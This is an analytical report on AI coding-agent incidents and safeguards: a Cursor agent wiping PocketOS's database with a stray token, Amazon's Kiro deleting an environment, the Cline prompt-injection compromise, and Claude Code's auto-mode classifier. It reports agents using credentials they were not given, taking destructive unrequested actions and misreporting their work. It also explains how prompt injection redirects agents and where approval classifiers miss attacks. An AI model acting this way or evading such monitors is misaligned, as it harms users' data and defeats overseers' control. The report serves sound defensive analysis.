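The missing delay also helps explain the loss. Railway had built its protections mainly into the screens that people click through. Its API deleted data immediately because customers' release scripts relied on commands running without delay. People normally write and test such scripts in advance, whereas an agent improvises, as a person might, but can send its commands through the interface meant for scripts. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use a newer connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and writes that an agent can't "go rogue" there. That claim is too confident, because an agent that also has a shell and finds an old token can still call the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did when it bypassed Railway's other safeguards.

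Crane doesn't say in his post whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. He quotes its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems. A filter that looks for file deletions or forced pushes could easily miss this command, because it looked like an ordinary web request. The filter would have to recognise that "volumeDelete", sent to this address, can erase a company's data. A person asked to approve the command might have noticed the word, or might have approved it out of habit.

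Railway's customers were blunter than its staff about how the token was stored. After sungkhum raised the incident on Railway's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply assured readers that they would be fine as long as they didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Someone in the thread also wished for more narrowly scoped keys.

### What Anthropic had already disclosed

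Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card, published in February, about eleven weeks before the deletion, reported that the model was at times "overly agentic" in coding and computer use, taking risky actions without first asking the user. Two cases from Anthropic's internal trials closely resemble the first half of the PocketOS incident. In one, an employee asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it knew belonged to somebody else, and used it. In the other, the model had no tool for searching the company's knowledge base, so it used a Slack token it found on the machine to post a question to a bot in a public channel from its user's account.

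Anthropic also described reckless measures that didn't involve tokens. When a process it had started appeared to be broken, the model once shut down all of the user's processes. Another time, it destroyed a user's existing changes in a repository.

Other results in the same document were reassuring. Anthropic built more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios and had an older model, Opus 4.5, grade each agent's behavior. Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than Opus 4.5 about destructive actions such as wiping data volumes. A customer who looked up the exact risk that later hit PocketOS would have found an improvement. The worrying and reassuring findings can both be true, because even a small risk per action adds up over many actions.

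The disclosure means Anthropic can't treat the agent's use of a stray token as a surprise. The company had seen the behaviour, judged it not serious enough to affect the release, and told the public. It had also found that prompting could reduce some of the model's excess initiative in coding, so it changed Claude Code. That change doesn't help people who use the same model in Cursor, which has its own harness and instructions.

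The warning was therefore most useful to Cursor. A company that sells access to a model can be expected to read the developer's safety report, and this one described the problem and a partial remedy. Cursor could have told the agent never to use credentials it hadn't been given, or required approval for commands that contain them. It may have done some of this, but the only system rule that Crane's post made public concerns destructive git commands.

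It would be unreasonable to expect PocketOS to have read the system card, since few small businesses read a technical report of more than 200 pages before choosing a model in a menu. Crane defends his set-up by stressing that he paid for the flagship model and not a cheaper one, but the system card gives some reason to doubt that this made his set-up safer. The skill that lets a model work around a missing login is part of what makes it good at finishing tasks.

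### Who was at fault?

Crane calls the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design, and leaves discussion of the model's part for later. His case against Railway is strong, at least on deletion, because Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion and its API didn't. Tom's Hardware read Railway's post as appearing to admit some culpability. Crane's case against Cursor is harder to assess without the session log and the approval settings. He says little about PocketOS's part, except that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. That is a fair complaint about Railway's set-up process. But even a token that could only remove web addresses could have cut customers off from the service, so it shouldn't have been kept in a stray file either.

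Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had called a "legacy endpoint", an old part of the API that lacked the delay. This account attributes the agent and the token to the customer and reduces Railway's part to an outdated endpoint. But Abdelwahab says Railway's API had always worked this way, and customers' scripts still depended on it. "Rogue" is also misleading, because Railway's API accepted the request as it would have from anyone holding the token.

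Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* includes a different reading, in which the agent "guessed wrong with root access" and the real question is why anyone gave it production credentials without a circuit breaker. This reading fits the first two rows of the table well. PocketOS didn't knowingly give the agent the token, but leaving it where an agent with a shell could read it had the same effect. The reading fits the later rows less well, because Railway was responsible for building most of the missing circuit breaker.

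Many headlines simply blamed the AI. The loss would certainly not have happened if the model had shown restraint, and Anthropic's own trials show that the model did have this weakness. But the model's restraint was also the one safeguard that nobody could guarantee. Crane himself makes this point when he writes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

Almost everyone involved could have prevented the loss, because any one of several barriers would have been enough. A more useful question is who knew about a gap and could easily have closed it. Railway had already built the delay for its dashboard, and Cooper told ABC News that the improvements Railway was making had been in development before the incident. Railway then closed the gap in the API within days. PocketOS could have removed the token from the file in minutes, but it didn't know how powerful the token was. By this test,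 Railway bears the most responsibility for the deletion and PocketOS a substantial share, while Anthropic's and Cursor's shares depend on facts that neither has made public. Whether any of them was legally negligent is a separate question.

### Amazon's Kiro: "user error, not AI error"

Amazon had been in a similar dispute over its own coding agent, Kiro, a few months earlier. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, had let Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December. According to GeekWire's summary, the newspaper's four sources said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the same details and Amazon's denial that AI was the cause.

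Amazon published a rebuttal blaming the disruption on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The only service affected was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief without giving a duration, and it didn't address the report that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment. The Financial Times had also described a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

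In its defence, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. If so, the access limits failed much as they did at PocketOS. That doesn't clear the agent, because excessive permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, not why it did. Gizmodo made the same objection, pointing out that an AI agent made this error even if a person could have.

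Amazon's remedy also suggests that the problem went beyond one badly configured role. The company made peer review mandatory for production access, so a second person now reviews access by engineers and their agents. Until then, Amazon's AI tools had reportedly had the same permissions as human operators, without peer review, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

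At PocketOS, the customer and the cloud provider were separate companies, and each published facts that the other had reason to leave out. Amazon, by contrast, made the tool, employed the engineer and ran the cloud, so outsiders have only its statement and anonymous sources. It also sells Kiro to its cloud customers, which gives it a motive to blame the user. In March, Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI didn't cause it.

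## Prompt injection: when text in a repository redirects the agent

In a prompt injection, someone tries to cause harm by planting text where an agent will read it. The deletions of PocketOS's database and Amazon's environment were different because, as far as anyone knows, nobody wanted them. Coding agents are easy to reach through planted text because they read so much written by strangers, including bug reports, code comments and other people's packages. In February 2026, an attacker apparently used a GitHub issue to get into Cline, a popular coding agent, and a tampered release followed.

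### The Cline release of February 2026

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the project set up an automated agent on 21 December 2025 to read and sort incoming issues. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude on GitHub's servers. Cline's settings let any GitHub user start the agent by opening an issue, and gave it access to a shell. Cline therefore relied on the model to ignore any improper instructions a stranger wrote.

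The triage agent could read the repository but not change it, and on GitHub it could write only to issues. But it shared temporary storage with the automated job that built Cline's nightly releases, and that job could use the tokens for publishing Cline's software. Anyone who gained control of the agent could reach the release job through the shared storage.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February, 39 days later. Cline then took 30 minutes to remove the agent and start replacing its tokens. One was for npm, the public registry from which developers install packages. Cline deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked, although the management page Cline checked showed no active tokens.

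At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown party used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant. Cline replaced the release and revoked the token about eight hours later. Cline gives no download figure, but the security company StepSecurity put the number at roughly 4,000 in *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

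Cline stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software and says it poses no security risk. That description is generous, because people didn't know they had installed the agent. The same token could also have been used to publish a release that stole passwords.

How the thief got the token is less certain than the rest. Cline explains how an attacker could have used an issue to reach it, but doesn't say that this attacker did. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, concludes that somebody found Khan's test material before he published his findings and used it against the triage agent. Consistent with this, Cline credits Khan with finding signs of a break-in in its nightly release jobs. If the investigation is right, the theft happened while Khan's report was still unanswered.

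### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

The running text that the harness sends to the model mixes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls. If that text consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) x₁ to xₜ, the model calculates

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

which is the probability of each possible next token, given all the earlier ones. A token from a stranger's issue enters this formula in the same way as a token from the user's request. Developers can mark which parts are data and train models to give instructions priority over them, but this produces a strong tendency, not a barrier.

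In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the typed text separately from the command, so the database can never interpret it as one. Language models have no separate channel for commands, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

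Even a perfect label on every piece of text wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent sometimes has to follow instructions from strangers. A good bug report, for example, includes steps for reproducing the bug, and an agent asked to investigate is supposed to follow them. The agent has to judge which instructions in an issue serve its task, and an attacker can write a harmful step that appears to do so.

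A misleading sentence can lead an agent that needs no approval to run a command, whereas a chatbot would only give a misleading answer, which the reader may doubt. Cline's agent started whenever someone opened an issue, so an attacker had to mislead only the model.

In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to focus on limiting what a misled model can do.

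### Limits on combining abilities

The best-known rule for preventing data theft through prompt injection comes from Simon Willison, who coined the term. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), published in June, warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into stealing data. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails even when the attacker fully deceives the model.

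Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the last of Willison's abilities to include changing things, such as deleting a file, as well as sending data out. It allows an agent at most two of the three abilities in one session. If the task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve the agent's actions. For an in-house coding agent that can change production systems, Meta suggests filtering what the agent reads by who wrote it.

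Willison welcomed the extension in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because his own rule covered only data theft. In a Hacker News discussion of the piece, he then described a flaw in Meta's diagram. It marked the combination of untrusted content and the power to change things as safe, but an agent with both can do harm without seeing any private data.

Cline's triage agent seemed to have exactly that pair, but it could also reach the publishing tokens through shared storage. It read strangers' text and could run commands, and its listed permissions gave it no access to private data, so a reviewer could easily have approved it under the Rule of Two. The rule works only if the designer knows what the agent can reach, and Cline's developers evidently didn't.

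Applying a different principle would have exposed the problem without that knowledge. David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista the principle that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger on GitHub may open an issue and comment on it, but no sensible project would give that stranger shell access. Cline came to the same view afterwards, writing that its arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

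### What an issue-handling agent can do without

The table applies Meta's three abilities to an agent that sorts issues for a public project.

| Ability removed | How to remove it | What the project loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted content | Handle only issues from known contributors | Most of the benefit, because strangers' issues still need sorting by hand |
| Reaching private data or sensitive systems | Run the agent in a separate environment with no tokens and no shared storage | Little, unless sorting requires private code or customers' logs |
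| Changing things or sending data out | Remove the shell and network access; let the agent choose labels from a fixed list and draft replies | The agent can't run code to reproduce a bug, and a person must check and post the replies |

The agent has to keep reading strangers' text to do its job. Removing its access to private data is the least disruptive change, and it would have protected Cline's tokens. Willison's objection to Meta's diagram is a good reason to remove the shell too. The agent could then no longer reproduce bugs automatically, but a project that needs this could run the code in a disposable sandbox with no secrets and no network. An attacker could still get a serious report labelled as a duplicate, which is a nuisance but easy to reverse.

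Cline went further and removed its AI triage altogether. It says any future automation will be read-only and have no shell.

For agents in general, Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, though injected text may still mislead the model. Such limits need to be thorough. In July, Willison described how Ayush Paul had got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer, even though Anthropic had restricted which web addresses the model could open. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

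### Who should have prevented the Cline release?

Cline bears most of the responsibility. It opened the agent to strangers, gave it shell access, left a precise warning unanswered for over five weeks and then deleted the wrong token. It could easily have corrected any of these mistakes, and as the maker of a coding agent, it was better placed than most projects to understand the danger.

The tool maker's defaults seem to have played a smaller part. Cline built the triage agent with claude-code-action, Anthropic's package for running Claude on GitHub. The setting that admitted everyone is called "allowed_non_write_users", which suggests that the package normally accepts only people who can already change the repository, and that Cline had to switch that protection off. Still, the package allowed a customer to give a shell to an agent open to everyone. A tool maker can recognise that combination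 as dangerous without knowing anything else about the customer, and could block it.

GitHub's design also contributed. It is easy to overlook that every automated job in a repository can access GitHub's temporary storage, even jobs that don't use it. The npm management page also did not list a token that still worked.

The case against a tool maker is stronger when it supplies the whole system. In July 2026, the security company Noma Security disclosed a weakness in GitHub's own Agentic Workflows. Levi (2026) explained in *GitLost* that an outsider could obtain data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one. According to Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, the agents could read across the whole organisation and post public comments, so they had all three of Willison's abilities. Cross adds that there were no confirmed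 attacks. GitHub built the feature, hosts the issues and enforces the permissions, so unless a customer had knowingly chosen such broad access, GitHub was best placed to keep an agent that answers strangers out of private code.

Anthropic was also the model developer in the Cline case. If the outside investigation is right, Claude followed text that it should have disregarded, and only Anthropic could train it to do so less often. But models were already known to fail in this way sometimes. Cline relied on the model's judgement alone, and so accepted the remaining risk on behalf of everyone who installed its software. Those people never dealt with the triage agent, and most had no practical way to notice that a routine update was unauthorised.

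### How far training has reduced the risk

Models have become much harder to mislead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people tried about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer to the user. Every model failed at times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the coding scenarios, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

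Contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Few attacks beat Opus 4.5, but those that did worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. The researchers conclude that better training isn't enough and that designers also need to limit what agents can do.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark built from a later set of contest scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

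Anthropic also used an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the results for models that reasoned at length before acting. "Probes" are extra checks that look for injected instructions in tool results before the model acts on them.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded |
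|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |

Between the two models, the success rate per attempt fell by a factor of more than twelve, while the number of scenarios with at least one success fell by less than half. The second measure may matter more for an issue-handling agent, because a stranger whose issue fails can open another. Two hundred suspicious issues would probably attract attention, though, so the test gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage. But the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, and one trained against Opus 5 itself might do better.

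An earlier study gives reason for caution about very low attack success rates. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper summarised by Willison, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Its 14 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

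The lowest attack success rates so far come from combining a trained model with outside checks. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews each action. In tests by the firm Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic published in August 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models using this mode. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time, as Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

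## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in place of the human approver

Anthropic built auto mode to replace permission prompts that many users seemed to accept without reading. It uses a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Anthropic tuned it to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, two of the four causes of dangerous actions, more than to defend against attackers.

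### How people approve commands in practice

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, its figure had risen to the 97% mentioned earlier. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop checking what they are approving.

A high approval rate doesn't prove this, since most of the commands are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Claude Code's rejection rates are better evidence, since users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably read the plans and skim the requests, although they can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the design.

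Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. An allow-rule approves matching commands in advance, and by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written one for shell commands. In Anthropic's breakdown, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything that starts with the name of an interpreter such as Python. (It's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.) An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so the second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run every command beginning with "python".

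Some approval prompts are hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but accepting it approves all the code in the script.

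Users who skip prompts may still be supervising the agent by watching its work and stepping in when something goes wrong. New users let about 20% of sessions run with every action approved automatically, and experienced users grant more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Supervising this way is reasonable for most coding, but it doesn't help against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

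### One command, step by step

The agent in Anthropic's incident log deleted the shared branches after its user asked it to "clean up old branches". Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order of the checks that auto mode would now apply to such a request.

Claude first lists the branches with a read-only command, which runs without review. Claude then requests the deletion, and Claude Code checks it against the user's rules. A deny rule would stop the command, an ask rule would bring up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule would let it run. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, including the Python ones, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

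If no rule applies, Claude Code checks whether the action is read-only or edits a file in the project folder. Nearly all such actions run without review. Anthropic reasons that developers can inspect edits afterwards in the project's history, but this works only for files included in that history, and only if someone looks. Deleting a shared branch is neither read-only nor a file edit, so the request goes to the classifier. The classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and is now Sonnet 5 by default.

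The classifier works in two stages. The first gives only a yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. In this case it should find that deleting shared branches is destructive and that the user never clearly asked for it, since "old branches" could have meant only those on the user's own machine.

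Claude then receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user. If the user then names the shared branches to delete, the classifier can allow the command. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return.

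Claude Code has nobody to prompt during an unattended run. In March, it ended the run when the limit was reached, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Anthropic has also loosened the default for pushes straight to a project's main branch. The original rules blocked these pushes because they bypass review by colleagues, and the current rules usually allow them. A deployer who wants a person to approve every push now has to add that rule to Claude Code's settings.

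### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes everything the agent wrote to explain itself, because the agent could otherwise argue for its action, for example by saying that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. This seems a sensible precaution, given how often agents in the GitHub complaints misreported their work.

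Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls from the classifier's input, because an attacker's text would arrive there. A separate probe screens those results for the agent. As a result of the removal, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

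Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest overeager actions when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent's only "user message" is the first agent's instruction, so everything in that instruction looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the human asked for, and reviews the second agent's work at the end.

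Auto mode would have been relevant to both database deletions described earlier. The classifier treats a user's "don't push" as a reason to block until the user lifts the instruction, so a second model would have checked the agent's actions against Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit. This is weaker than a real freeze because Claude Code condenses earlier text in long sessions and can lose the instruction. Auto mode's default rules also block the token search and the unrequested deletion that occurred at PocketOS, but they didn't apply there because PocketOS was using Cursor.

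### The March results

Anthropic measured the classifier's false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. The table shows the results Anthropic published at launch for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
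| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also clears some actions that the first stage rightly flagged. Anthropic had a practical reason to accept this. In a task with 250 tool calls, a false-positive rate of 8.5% would wrongly block about 21 calls, enough to use up the session's limit of twenty, while a rate of 0.4% would wrongly block one.

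Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is an uncertain one, because 17% of 52 is only about nine misses. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate (9/52, or 0.173), n is the number of cases (52), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074, or roughly 9% to 30%.

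In the earlier illustration, an agent taking 5,000 actions had a 39% chance of at least one harmful action. A classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions would cut this to about 8%, or to about 5% or 14% at the ends of the interval for the miss rate. Even 14% would be a large improvement, but a company running hundreds of such agents should still expect some harmful actions to get through.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error in a small sample. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those could well be harder for a classifier to catch too.

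### Why consent is the hard part

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a command that would overwrite shared history or delete something, but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR" (the pull request), and the classifier treated this as approval for a force push, which can erase colleagues' work. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

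The classifier has to infer from earlier messages whether the user would approve an action, whereas a person answering a permission prompt gives consent directly. Requiring exact wording blocks much of what people want, since few users spell out every command, but accepting general requests lets the agent decide how far they extend. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no revision whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

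Under the current rules, users must be specific when they approve destructive actions. To allow a force-push, for example, the user has to name the branch. An approval normally covers only one action. A few prohibitions, such as the one on sending secrets outside, apply whatever the user says in the conversation.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on requests whose purpose was clear but whose target or scope was not. It missed most of the actions that went too far, a much larger share than in Anthropic's own test. Some of the missed actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. The researchers attribute the gap to their harder requests and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's figure. A team that often makes vague requests such as "tidy this up" can probably expect a miss rate between the two.

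### People against the classifier

For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

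Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, so adding them as a second check after the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The commands that got past the classifier were, if anything, harder for people to catch as well.

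The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Approval fatigue seems to explain the decline, but it can't be the main reason they approved so many, because they approved 83% even at the start, when they had little reason to be tired. The main reason may be the setting. The testers weren't working in their own code and had nothing to lose, while a developer who sees a command aimed at the company's live database has a much stronger reason to stop.

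The test also suited the classifier. The dangerous command was obvious and unrelated to the tester's task, so the question of consent hardly arose. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands either side refused during the study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

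Every session in the comparison had already been flagged, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary work. Anthropic also didn't assign people to a mode. In March it had warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work under manual approval, which could produce a gap like this even if the two modes were equally safe.

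### Tests by outside firms

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared a set of attacks that the classifier had missed with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about the coding environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had withheld. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

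Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot for working out methods and raises several open design questions, including when a monitor should step in. Suppose an agent writes a risky change into a script and runs the script an hour later. A monitor that blocks such edits may stop a lot of harmless work, but one that waits for the script to run has fewer chances to prevent the harm.

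Trajectory Labs' 720 failed prompt-injection attempts, mentioned earlier, came from 72 scenarios, each run ten times. They are weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because the three Claude models' training made them nearly as resistant without it. With permission checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts across the three models.

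The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. Trajectory Labs used a plain browser connection without either company's usual browser protections, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### Is it safer than manual review?

Anthropic writes that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure. The outside firms tested no human approvers, so only the tester study and the flagged sessions compared auto mode with people. Anthropic ran or commissioned all of this research and has a commercial interest in the results. By Anthropic's count, auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests.

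The evidence supports the narrower claim that auto mode catches far more obvious dangers than somebody clicking through prompts. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for the artificial setting to explain completely. But the evidence doesn't show that auto mode beats a careful developer who knows which database is live. Anthropic conceded in March that for someone who checks every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

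Nobody seems to know how many such developers there are. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found no earlier study of how developers decide on individual permission requests while they work. It's also unclear whether people who review an agent's code carefully give its commands the same attention. A careful reviewer would have an advantage in judging whether they had consented to an action, because they made the original request, but would struggle with commands whose effects the permission prompt doesn't show.

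The change of approver also matters for responsibility. Under manual approval, a tool maker can point out that the user accepted the command. In auto mode, the tool maker's classifier approves it under rules the tool maker wrote, often because the user never changed a default. Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, said in InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* that most governance documents still name a human as the approver.

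### The case for a sandbox

When auto mode appeared in March, Willison said he remained unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are non-deterministic, meaning the same model can judge similar commands differently. He wanted his agents to run in a sandbox with fixed rules instead.

By August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it had let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He planned to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

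Attackers can defeat the classifier. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic regards auto mode as a best-effort check and considers isolation and network control the real boundary. LangChain likewise calls a similar mode in its own coding agent an "authorization heuristic" and not sandbox containment.

Anthropic objects to relying on a sandbox alone because of the upkeep. Each new capability has to be configured, and every connection the agent needs weakens the isolation. A sandbox also can't distinguish good from bad uses of access the agent legitimately has. If the task requires pushing code, the sandbox has to allow pushes, including bad ones. These are good reasons to use the classifier and a sandbox together, which Claude Code allows, but they don't show that the classifier can replace the sandbox.

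Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For actions that must never happen, it recommends that an organisation's administrators set a deny rule, which applies before the classifier and can't be overridden by the user or the agent. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", although interactive sessions on nearly every plan now start in it. Sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

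### Codex: the sandbox first, then a reviewer

OpenAI's Auto-review, released for Codex in April 2026, is closer to what Willison wants. The agent works inside a sandbox, where most actions need no approval. When it requests permission to do something outside the sandbox, such as reach a blocked website or edit a file there, a second agent decides in place of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but the reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask. In tests on invented cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because Anthropic's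 52 cases were real.

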